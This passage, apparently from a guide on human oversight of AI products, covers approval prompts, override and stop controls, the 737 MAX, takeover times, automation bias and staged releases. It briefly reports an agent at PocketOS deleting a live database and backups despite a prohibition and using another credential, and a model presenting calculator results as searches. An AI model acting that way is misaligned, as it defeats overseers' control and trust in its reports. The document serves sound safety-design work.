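A confirmation step requires someone to approve a destructive action before it happens. At PocketOS, it would have helped only if the request had gone to a person through a channel the agent couldn't use to reply, such as a message to Crane's phone. Requiring the volume's name in the command would have made no difference, since an agent can supply the name itself.

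The wording of an approval prompt also matters. Crane would surely have refused a request to delete his live database and its backups, but he might have approved the actual command, which identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial agents show just the raw command on one line.

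The usual objection to confirmations is that they slow work down and people soon approve them by habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this habit approval fatigue. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though that figure alone proves little because most commands are safe. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session where one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

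The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with its automated check. But working developers describe similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents and 43% among those who didn't, so warnings alone probably won't make people more careful.

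Letting people approve a whole class of actions in advance saves time, but they may not mean the approval to be permanent. In a small study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. It also describes an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated agent. Rules that participants wrote blocked fewer of the agent's unrequested actions than either case-by-case approval or an automated check.

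The best reply to the objection is to make most actions reversible and reserve confirmations for those that aren't. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them, so the agent can work without asking about each command. It asks the user before allowing sensitive access that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. In 8 of 11 tests with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed it. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and interrupted users less.

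Users may also come to accept the final list of changes out of habit, but they face one decision instead of dozens. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, which is some evidence that people take larger decisions more seriously, though many may just want the work done differently. YoloFS also can't recall an email or a payment, so those need a confirmation beforehand or a compensating action afterwards.

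An automated check can supplement human approval. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company had shown to testers. This was far more than the testers blocked, but the check missed about one in nine. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Approval fatigue also weakens the refill assistant's fallback for a bad update, listed in the table, in which clinicians approve all 400 refills a day. By the second day of overtime, many of them will be approving by habit. The team could instead have clinicians review only the refills that differ from the last prescription or that patients need that day, and hold the rest while auditors check a sample, since a refill is easy to cancel before the assistant orders it.

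## Giving people the means to correct, stop and take over

A clinician who rejects a wrong refill and an engineer who switches off the assistant for the whole clinic are both using overrides. They need different controls because their overrides work at different speeds and leave different things unfinished. If a product has only an off switch, users must either accept a wrong answer or lose the service, and many will accept the wrong answer.

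### Kinds of override

Six kinds of override cover most products. The entries here are for the invented refill assistant.

| Override | Who can use it | How fast it must work | Work in progress | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss or edit one draft | Any clinician who reads it | Before the assistant orders the medicine | Other drafts continue | Until a doctor changes the prescription |
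| Veto one order | A clinician or the pharmacist | Before the patient collects the medicine | The pharmacy cancels this order only | For good; the assistant may not resend it |
| Pause | Anyone on the staff | Within seconds | Unsent orders wait in a visible queue | Until someone resumes it; an alarm sounds after 4 hours |
| Stop | Anyone on the staff | Within seconds | The run ends, and staff get a list of orders whose outcome is unknown | Until a clinician has checked the assistant and restarts it |
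| Take over by hand | Clinicians and duty pharmacists | Within hours, or minutes for urgent refills | The person receives the draft, the record and a list of steps already taken | Until that person hands the work back |
| Switch a feature off for everyone | The clinical lead or the engineer on call | Within minutes | Drafts go to staff | Through restarts and updates, until someone switches it on again |

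A pause keeps the assistant's working state so that it can resume, while a stop ends the run. Pausing is useful when someone can settle a doubt quickly. After a few hours, the saved state may be out of date because a doctor may have changed a prescription, so the assistant should reread the records before resuming.

In this clinic, stopping is easier than restarting because a needless stop creates some manual work, while a careless restart can send out more wrong orders. In a robotaxi, a passenger's stop button should make the car look for a safe place to stop rather than simply cut its power.

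A correction does little good if the product later overwrites it. If a clinician edits the dose in a draft but not in the record behind it, next month's draft will contain the old dose. An update may also turn a feature back on after staff have switched it off. The team should store each correction where the assistant reads its data, with a name and a date, and the assistant should ask before replacing one. Corrections can go out of date, so a newer prescription from the patient's doctor should override an old edit.

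*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), which predates today's agents, condensed 168 recommendations into 18 guidelines for designers. Under these guidelines, users should be able to easily dismiss unwanted services, easily edit or recover from wrong results, and set global controls on what the system monitors and how it behaves. In an early trial, several evaluators mistook changing a setting for correcting a single result, so the team added the word "global" to distinguish the two. Users can also confuse them and believe that deleting a bad suggestion will stop the product from ever making it again.

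Amershi and colleagues then asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples in 20 popular products, including music recommenders, email filters and voice assistants. After removing duplicates and misreadings, the team had 313 cases of a product following a guideline and 277 of a product breaking one. Products broke the guideline on global controls more often than they followed it. The study shows that practitioners can recognise these guidelines in real products. It didn't measure whether users correct more errors when a product follows them. Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* warns against treating the list as a simple checklist.

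The guideline on dismissal needs some adapting for agents. A listener can dismiss a bad song recommendation by scrolling past it, but if a clinician ignores a bad refill suggestion, the assistant may order the refill anyway. So the team has to decide what happens when nobody responds, and an action that is hard to reverse shouldn't go ahead without a response.

### What a stop should act on

The simplest stop control sends the model a message telling it to stop. This works only if the model reads the message, interprets it correctly and complies. An agent waiting for a long command to finish may not read the message until the command ends, and a program stuck in a loop may never read it. The fault that led someone to use the control may also be in the model itself. By Crane's account, a written prohibition did not stop the agent at PocketOS.

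A stop should instead remove the product's ability to act, whatever the model does next.

- Cancelling the assistant's permissions makes its next order fail. This doesn't recall an order that the pharmacy has already accepted, and some credentials keep working until they expire. An agent may also find another credential, as the one at PocketOS did.
- Ending the process, meaning the running program, prevents further steps. Jobs that the program has passed to other machines may continue, and many systems automatically restart a program that has ended.
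- Cutting the power to a robot's motors works even if all its software has failed. But an arm may drop whatever it is holding, unless it has brakes that engage when the power goes.

A single button could cancel the refill assistant's permissions, end its process, and then list every order whose outcome is unknown. The button has to run outside the assistant so that a frozen assistant can't block it, and the assistant must not be able to restart itself.

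Stopping an agent completely is often more than the fault requires. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a control layer between an agent and the systems it changes. Besides allowing or denying an action, this layer can pause the agent, pass the decision to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it or roll it back. Narrowing permissions suits the refill assistant after a bad update, because it can still produce drafts without permission to order.

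In Tallam's design, an action goes ahead only if every relevant control confirms it, so a broken control blocks the agent. The component that makes the decisions took less than ten microseconds per decision, which is too short for users to notice. However, Tallam tested only that component, not the whole design with a working agent.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A working override doesn't help if people can't find and use it in the time available. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX 8 airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The software involved, MCAS, used fixed rules rather than a trained model, but the pilots faced a problem that can arise with any automated product.

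MCAS was meant to push the nose down, by moving the adjustable surface on the tail called the stabiliser, when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. A wrong reading from one sensor could set it off. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes two ways for pilots to override it. Switches on the control wheel moved the stabiliser back, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS acted again five seconds later. A pair of cutout switches between the seats disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor.

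On Lion Air flight 610, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push with the wheel switches until the last few, which they only partly corrected. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault. Their captain turned off the stabiliser motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and turned it off again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. The Independent reports that a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, had helped them solve the problem.

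On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the crew did use the cutout switches, but by then the stabiliser was already out of position and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The switches had disconnected the pilots' electric control of the stabiliser along with MCAS. The flight recorder shows two brief electric adjustments about half a minute before the crash, which suggests that the crew had turned the motor back on, perhaps to regain that control. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. Stopping a fault doesn't undo its effects, and this override also removed the easiest way to undo them. A software team would make the same mistake if its stop button locked both the agent and staff out of the records.

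Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and respond immediately. In its simulator tests, it moved the stabiliser without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement, so the pilots didn't experience the fault's other effects, which included a shaking control column and warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. On the real flights, pilots faced these effects along with the nose-down movement. Indonesian investigators, whose findings AirInsight reproduces, concluded that nothing in the cockpit directly connected the movement with the right procedure. Pilots' manuals also had no information about MCAS.

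Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond to this condition within four seconds. The US House Transportation Committee (2020) found that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the condition "catastrophic". The NTSB's report, which drew on preliminary findings, provides evidence about the assumptions, but the agency's announcement explains that it did not analyse the pilots' actions. A team testing an override should start from the original fault, so that the people in the test face every alarm that comes with it.

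The earlier crew's success didn't help the next crew either. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, one contributing factor to the crash was a maintenance log that mentioned neither the shaking control column nor the procedure the earlier crew had used. Any override may indicate a fault, so a product should record each one automatically and show it to the next person in charge.

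### How quickly people take over

Researchers have measured response times most thoroughly in cars that can drive themselves for part of a trip and then need the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 108 km/h travels about 82 metres. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and some conditions made a large difference within the same study.

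| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the system's limit | +1.35 seconds |
| Driver holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Driver reading or watching something hands-free | +0.29 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Alert by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone | −1.41 seconds |

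The figures for closed eyes and for types of alert come from five or fewer studies each. Taking over more slowly when given more time isn't necessarily bad, since drivers who aren't rushed can look around before they act. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review in which longer warnings led to slower but better takeovers. According to that review, a warning of less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, 10 seconds is adequate.

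The average time drivers take to resume control is a poor basis for a deadline because many drivers need longer. Suppose, as an invented example, that drivers' times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution, the lopsided curve typical of reaction times. If a car allowed 2.7 seconds, 41% of drivers would need longer. Even with 6 seconds, about 1 in 40 would respond too late. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that in the real data some individuals took much longer than the averages, and that collisions happen among those slow cases. They add that the analysis covers how fast people took over, not how well.

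Real drivers probably take over more slowly than the participants in these studies. Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car, and people who volunteer for an experiment are likely to expect something to happen. A remote worker watching several vehicles may take even longer. No person can react fast enough to some events, such as the Cruise car's pullover.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

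Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that the better automation gets, the harder it can become for people to correct it, stop it or take over. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft. In Bainbridge's account, a designer automates a process because human operators are slow and make mistakes. The operators still do whatever the designer couldn't automate. They must also watch the automation and take over when it fails, and both jobs are difficult for someone who no longer does the work.

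Watching is difficult because even highly motivated people can't pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to something that rarely changes. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. If the company installed the computer because it makes better and faster decisions than the operator, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

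Taking over is difficult because people lose skills they don't practice and struggle to recall knowledge they rarely use. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. The first people to supervise an automated plant can rely on skills from manual work, but their successors never acquire them. Bainbridge therefore concludes that the most successful automation, which people rarely need to correct, may require the most spending on training.

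Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a failure develops. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. In other cases, operators need regular practice, either by running the process themselves for part of each shift or by using a simulator. Since nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, training should teach general strategies as well as set responses. Automation should also fail in ways that are easy to notice, but chatbot failures are often hard to spot.

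The paper is an argument supported by earlier studies, not a new experiment. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the idea to the usual remedies, including training and procedures, which can also make a problem worse. Approval prompts are an example because they cause fatigue.

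The refill clinic could apply Bainbridge's advice by having clinicians write 20 of the day's 400 refills without seeing the assistant's drafts. This would keep the clinicians in practice, and the team could compare their refills with the assistant's as an extra audit. The work might take an hour a day, and managers will be tempted to cut it after a few months without trouble.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

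Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without checking it properly. It affects people while they are working with the AI, unlike loss of skill, which affects how they perform without it. Most testers in Anthropic's approval test let a dangerous command through. This is a recent sign of the bias, though habit and haste could also have led to that result.

People may also pay less attention before the AI has suggested anything. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two early experiments on this. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during bowel examinations when an AI tool was marking growths. In the other, physicians reading breast scans were significantly worse at detection when they expected computer help. An override button doesn't help people who have stopped looking,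 because they won't notice a reason to press it.

Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system if errors were planted in it to keep them alert. Planted errors therefore belong in training sessions, or in live work only if staff know about them and the software removes any they miss.

Budzyń and colleagues studied how well doctors perform colonoscopies without AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared examinations without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of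 648 patients afterwards. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and the fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

The comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. Even with the AI switched on, detection was 25.3%, lower than the earlier rate without it, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the tool should have made up for much of the loss. A change in patients or a heavier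 workload may therefore explain part of the fall.

The speed of the change is another reason to be cautious about calling it a loss of skill. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience and seem unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If that is right, a reminder at the start of each unassisted session might help more than retraining.

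*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that medical AI reduces skill. A later trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such effect. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after it was removed, and counted patients with at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

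| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate following the tool's removal differed significantly from its starting rate. For the experienced doctors, the result is consistent with a modest decline but not with one as large as in Poland, although the two studies counted different growths. The evidence for the less experienced group is weaker because three of its seven members performed 25 or fewer examinations after the tool's removal. Early use of AI may even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with it later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included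 only six people and used existing records.

The Norwegian trial has the stronger design for measuring lasting loss, since it was planned in advance and each doctor served as their own comparison. However, its doctors stopped using the tool, while the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without it. Many products will be used as in Poland, with AI available except during outages. If unaided work is safe, a team can check for the problem by switching its tool off on randomly chosen days and comparing the results over time.

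### When overrides lower accuracy

A common objection to overrides is that people will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the AI is usually better than they are, letting them change its decisions could increase errors. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse when a computer helped the operators, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

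Overrides reduce the number of errors only if people correct more than they introduce. In an invented example, a hospital's AI sorts 1,000 referral letters into urgent and routine, and labels 950 correctly. Staff read every letter and can change its label. They correct half of the 50 wrong labels but also change 4% of the 950 right ones. This removes 25 errors and adds 38, so the total rises from 50 to 63.

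errors after review = 50 − 25 + 38 = 63

Review has lowered accuracy from 95% to 93.7%. With two possible labels, it reduces the number of errors only if:

AI's error rate > share of right labels changed ÷ (share of right labels changed + share of wrong labels changed)

For this hospital, the threshold is an AI error rate of 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.5), or 7.4%. The same staff with the same habits improve the results when the AI's error rate is above that threshold and make them worse when it is below.

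| Situation | Errors before review | Corrected | Introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, staff review every letter | 50 | 25 | 38 | 63 |
| After a bad update, staff review every letter | 200 | 100 | 32 | 132 |
| Normal operation, staff review only 190 doubtful letters | 50 | 20 | 6 | 36 |

So the objection applies to this hospital's normal operation but not to the period after the bad update, when review prevents 68 errors. Much of an override's value comes in weeks when the AI is worse than anyone expected, and an average over good weeks leaves that out. Automation bias is also easy to miss in good weeks. Staff who changed only 20% of wrong labels and 1% of right ones would leave about 50 errors in normal operation, which looks better than 63. After the bad update, they would leave 168 errors instead of 132.

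The last row of the table shows a better option than removing the override. The software picks out the 190 letters on which its confidence is lowest, and these include 40 of the 50 errors. Staff correct half of those 40 and wrongly change 4% of the other 150. The hospital ends up with fewer errors than with full review or no review, as long as low confidence is a good guide to where the software makes mistakes. It may not be after a bad update, so staff should also read a random sample of the remaining letters. Where the law requires human oversight of every decision, the hospital may not have this option.

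The calculation counts all errors equally, but an urgent letter marked routine could delay a cancer diagnosis, while a routine letter marked urgent takes up an early appointment. Full review in normal operation is worth having if the errors staff correct are, on average, more than about one and a half times as harmful as those they introduce (38 ÷ 25). The hospital can improve that balance by letting any staff member raise a letter to urgent with one click and requiring a second opinion to lower it.

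Staff will also do better if they have information that the AI lacks, such as what a patient said on the phone that morning. If the hospital asks for a short reason with each change, it can see which changes are based on new facts and which are guesses. The number of overrides doesn't show whether they help. In normal operation staff change 63 labels, and only an independent check would show that 38 of them were already correct. The hospital should also check some of the labels that staff left alone, because these include the 25 errors they missed.

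## Releasing an update in stages

A staged release would have applied the hospital's bad update to a small share of the referral letters first, and the team could have withdrawn it before it reached the rest. This works only if the old version is still available, so the team has to prepare for a rollback before any user sees the new one.

### Preparing for withdrawal

A team can return only to a version it has recorded in full. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) treats the whole configuration, here the release bundle, as the unit of rollback. Each part of the bundle needs a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, would add to the bundle the switches that turn features on and off and the steps for converting stored data back.

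Many products rely on a model that another company hosts and can change without renaming it. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 prompts to seven Claude models, three to five times each. One model's database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. With so few runs, ordinary randomness could explain the difference, but the team had no way to check. A company that relies on a hosted model can ask for a fixed, dated version where the provider offers one, and rerun its own tests daily.

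The previous bundle should stay loaded on working machines, since copying large weights back from an archive prolongs the harm. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a platform for guardrails, the filters that block attacks on language models. The platform runs several versions side by side and routes each customer to one of them, so a rollback only requires changing the route. Keeping both versions running requires extra hardware.

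Data often makes a rollback impossible. Suppose the new refill assistant stores doses as milligrams per day, and the old one expects milligrams per tablet. After a week, the old version can't safely read that week's records. The team should have the new version write both formats and delete the old format only when the team no longer expects to roll back. Search indexes have the same problem when an update changes the encoder. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) belongs to a line of research on encoders that stay comparable across updates, but most of these methods require training the new model with the old one as a reference. It is simpler to build a second index and keep the first. The team should also save a snapshot of an agent's memory before the update, or the restored version will read notes that the faulty one wrote.

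### Running the new version unseen

The least expensive way to test an update is to run it on old cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, strips out identifying details, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write its own. Automated graders then count the bad replies. The study used about 1.3 million conversations and covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

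Some forecasts were much worse. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking" 1.7 times per 100,000 turns. Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator and presenting the result as a search. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times higher, mainly because the replay didn't match the live system closely enough. Over all 20 categories, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. They were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and large changes are the ones a team most needs to know about.

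Replay can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. It also covers only the next reply and misses how people will act differently once they have the new model. If the trial goes badly, the team can hold the model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

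A shadow deployment runs the new version alongside the old one on current cases and records the new version's answers without using them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends it for high-risk uses such as clinical software, where it can test accuracy without risk to patients. Shadow running reveals crashes, delays and costs under real load, and every case where the two versions disagree. Clinicians never see the new drafts, so it can't show how they would respond to them. It is also less informative for agents. The shadow copy of the refill assistant must not be allowed to place orders, so its run no longer resembles a real one after the first blocked order.

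### A small group and a comparison group

The next stage, often called a canary release, gives the new version to a few real users. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours before widening the release. That may suit a large chatbot, but in the refill clinic, 10% of traffic for 48 hours is 80 refills, which is too few to find anything but a gross fault.

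The team should choose the group at random, because volunteers and staff tend to be more forgiving and better at working around errors. It should also limit what the new version may do. Lonkar suggests restricting an agent's tools, data and number of actions during this stage, and forbidding it to modify itself, since a modified agent would no longer be the one that passed the tests.

A comparison group stays on the old version throughout. Without one, the team would have to compare this week with last week, and a flu outbreak or a new doctor could raise rejections under either version. The groups have to be separate, because if both versions use the same memory or the same queue of staff, a fault in the new version can also harm the comparison group and make the update look less harmful than it is.

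### How many cases it takes

Suppose 0.1% of the old version's outputs are harmful and the team wants to know if an update has doubled that to 0.2%. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real doubling. With p₁ as the old rate and p₂ as the new one:

cases in each group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

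The 7.85 comes from the two chosen probabilities. Each group needs about 23,500 independent cases, and the test still fails to detect a doubling one time in five. If the comparison group is many times larger, the smaller group still needs about 15,700 cases.

A hypothetical chatbot with 100,000 uses an hour that sent 5% of its traffic to the update would reach 23,500 uses in under five hours. The refill clinic, at 40 refills a day, would need 19 months. A small product therefore has to watch for a problem more common than serious harm, such as rejected drafts. Detecting a rise in rejected drafts from 2% to 5% takes only about 585 cases in each group.

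An update may still cause harm even if reviewers find none in the cases they check. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing no harmful case in n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A team that finds no harm in 3,000 cases can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.1%. At 400 refills a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean a harmful refill every two and a half days. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful case. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

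### Repeated looks, repeat users and slow harms

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test at the end. Teams usually watch a dashboard, and every look adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced looks, an update that changes nothing has about a 19% chance of appearing significantly different at least once. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the looks, so that each of the ten is tested at 0.5%. This raises the number of cases needed by about 70%. Statistical methods designed for planned repeated testing require far fewer extra cases.

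It makes sense to let a team withdraw an update at any time but decide whether to widen its release only on dates set in advance. Frequent checks for harm lead to some needless withdrawals, which a team can tolerate if it can roll back quickly. Frequent checks on whether to widen the release are worse because they give a harmful update several chances to pass.

The calculations also assume independent cases, and 20 answers to one user are not independent. If the model misunderstands that person's dialect, most of the 20 may be wrong. To allow for this, the team multiplies the number of cases by:

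1 + (outputs per user − 1) × correlation within a user

With 20 outputs per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 68,000 outputs instead of 23,500. In the extreme case, where a harm depends entirely on who the user is, 3,000 harm-free outputs from 150 users count as only 150 cases, and up to 2% of users could still be affected. The team should also assign each user, rather than each request, to one version. Otherwise the same user gets both versions, and nobody can tell which caused a later problem.

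A 48-hour trial can't reveal a harm that takes a month to develop, however many cases it includes. A slightly low dose may not show in a patient's blood pressure for weeks, and clinicians may only gradually stop checking the AI's output. People may even prefer the harmful version at first if the fault is flattery, as it was in the GPT-4o update. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) separate measures that can't be calculated until the correct answer is known from those available immediately, such as signs of corrupted input. A team can release the update to more people based on the immediate measures, but it should keep a comparison group on the old version until the slower ones arrive, and keep the old bundle ready for just as long. The comparison group goes without the improvement during that time, so the team shouldn't extend the wait for a harm it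 has no plan to measure.

### Better on average, worse for some

An update can raise the average score and still cause negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in updates of small open language models. The table shows the change from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The bottom row is calculated from the overall gain.

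| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 880 | 365 (negative flips) |
| Old version wrong | about 430 | about 1,325 |

Accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the new model gave wrong answers to 29% of the questions that the old one had answered correctly. Some of those earlier answers were probably lucky guesses, since the old model was right only 42% of the time and the new errors were concentrated among questions it had been unsure about. On school mathematics, which the old model handled well, the updated model got 31 of the 1,196 questions that the old one had answered correctly wrong, or 2.6%.

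The idea goes back to *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), which studied whether an update is compatible with what users have learned about the old version. In its example, a doctor has learned to trust a program's predictions for elderly patients. An update raises the program's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the remaining errors now fall on elderly patients, and the doctor has no reason to start checking its predictions for them. The term "negative flip" came in 2021, from work on image recognition.

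The workshop paper *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) used a game to test how updating an AI affects the people who work with it. Online workers sorted 150 objects with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time and whose errors followed a pattern they could learn, such as always failing on blue squares. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could also have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers did better if the update added no new kinds of error. If it added some, they did worse than workers whose AI had not improved. The workers had no expertise in the task, so a doctor might notice new errors sooner than they did, but a doctor also has less time to learn a program's pattern of errors.

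Replacing a search component has similar effects. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced an old keyword search with each of three newer methods. All three found relevant passages for more questions overall. On a set of financial questions, one fixed 184 failures but broke 28 of the 306 searches that had worked. Merging the old and new rankings reduced such losses but often reduced the gain too. On a set of general questions, merging cut one method's broken searches from 97 to 23 and its net gain from 1,177 to 873.

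Another remedy sends the riskiest requests back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested this in three small trials, sending back 10% of requests. Overall accuracy clearly improved in only one trial, by 1.8 percentage points on 164 programming tasks. In the other two, the old model also failed on some requests that the new one would have got right. No single warning sign reliably identified the flips across tasks.

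Replay and shadow running are the best stages for counting flips, because both versions answer the same cases. In a canary release, each case goes to only one version, so the team can compare averages but can't count flips. Random variation also causes flips, so the team should run the old version twice on the same cases before attributing flips to the update. It should then sort the remaining flips by consequence, since one wrong dose of a blood thinner matters more than ten changes of wording.

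### Setting the withdrawal thresholds

Before the team sees any results, it should write down what would make it withdraw an update. Afterwards, people who have spent months on the update will find reasons to dismiss a bad number. Here is an invented plan for the refill assistant.

| Stage | Exposure | Shortest stay | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 1,000 past refills, no patients | Until staff have checked every changed dose | Any dangerous negative flip |
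| Shadow | 400 refills a day, no orders | 5 days | Any dangerous negative flip, or drafts too slow for the day's queue |
| Small group | 40 a day, clinicians read every draft | 10 days | 15 rejections in 400 drafts, or one dangerous negative flip |
| Half the patients | 200 a day, clinicians read 60 from each version | 10 days | 10 more rejections than in the comparison group, out of 600 each |
| All but a comparison group | 360 a day | 8 weeks | Twice the comparison group's rate of dosing problems, with at least 10 cases |

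The team calculated the threshold of 15 rejections in 400. If the rejection rate is still 2%, the team expects 8 rejections and has about a 2% chance of seeing at least 15. If the rate has risen to 5%, it expects 20 and has about a 90% chance of seeing at least 15. The circuit breaker that sampled 50 drafts would have caught the same rise only 24% of the time.

Withdrawing an update at the first dangerous error would be a poor rule if the old version made such errors too. At an error rate of 0.1%, an unchanged product has a 33% chance of making at least one in 400 refills. The plan's trigger for withdrawal is therefore a negative flip, a case that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. When a clinician finds a dangerous draft, the team runs the old version on the same record. If the old version also gets it wrong, the update didn't cause the error, although the product still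 needs fixing.

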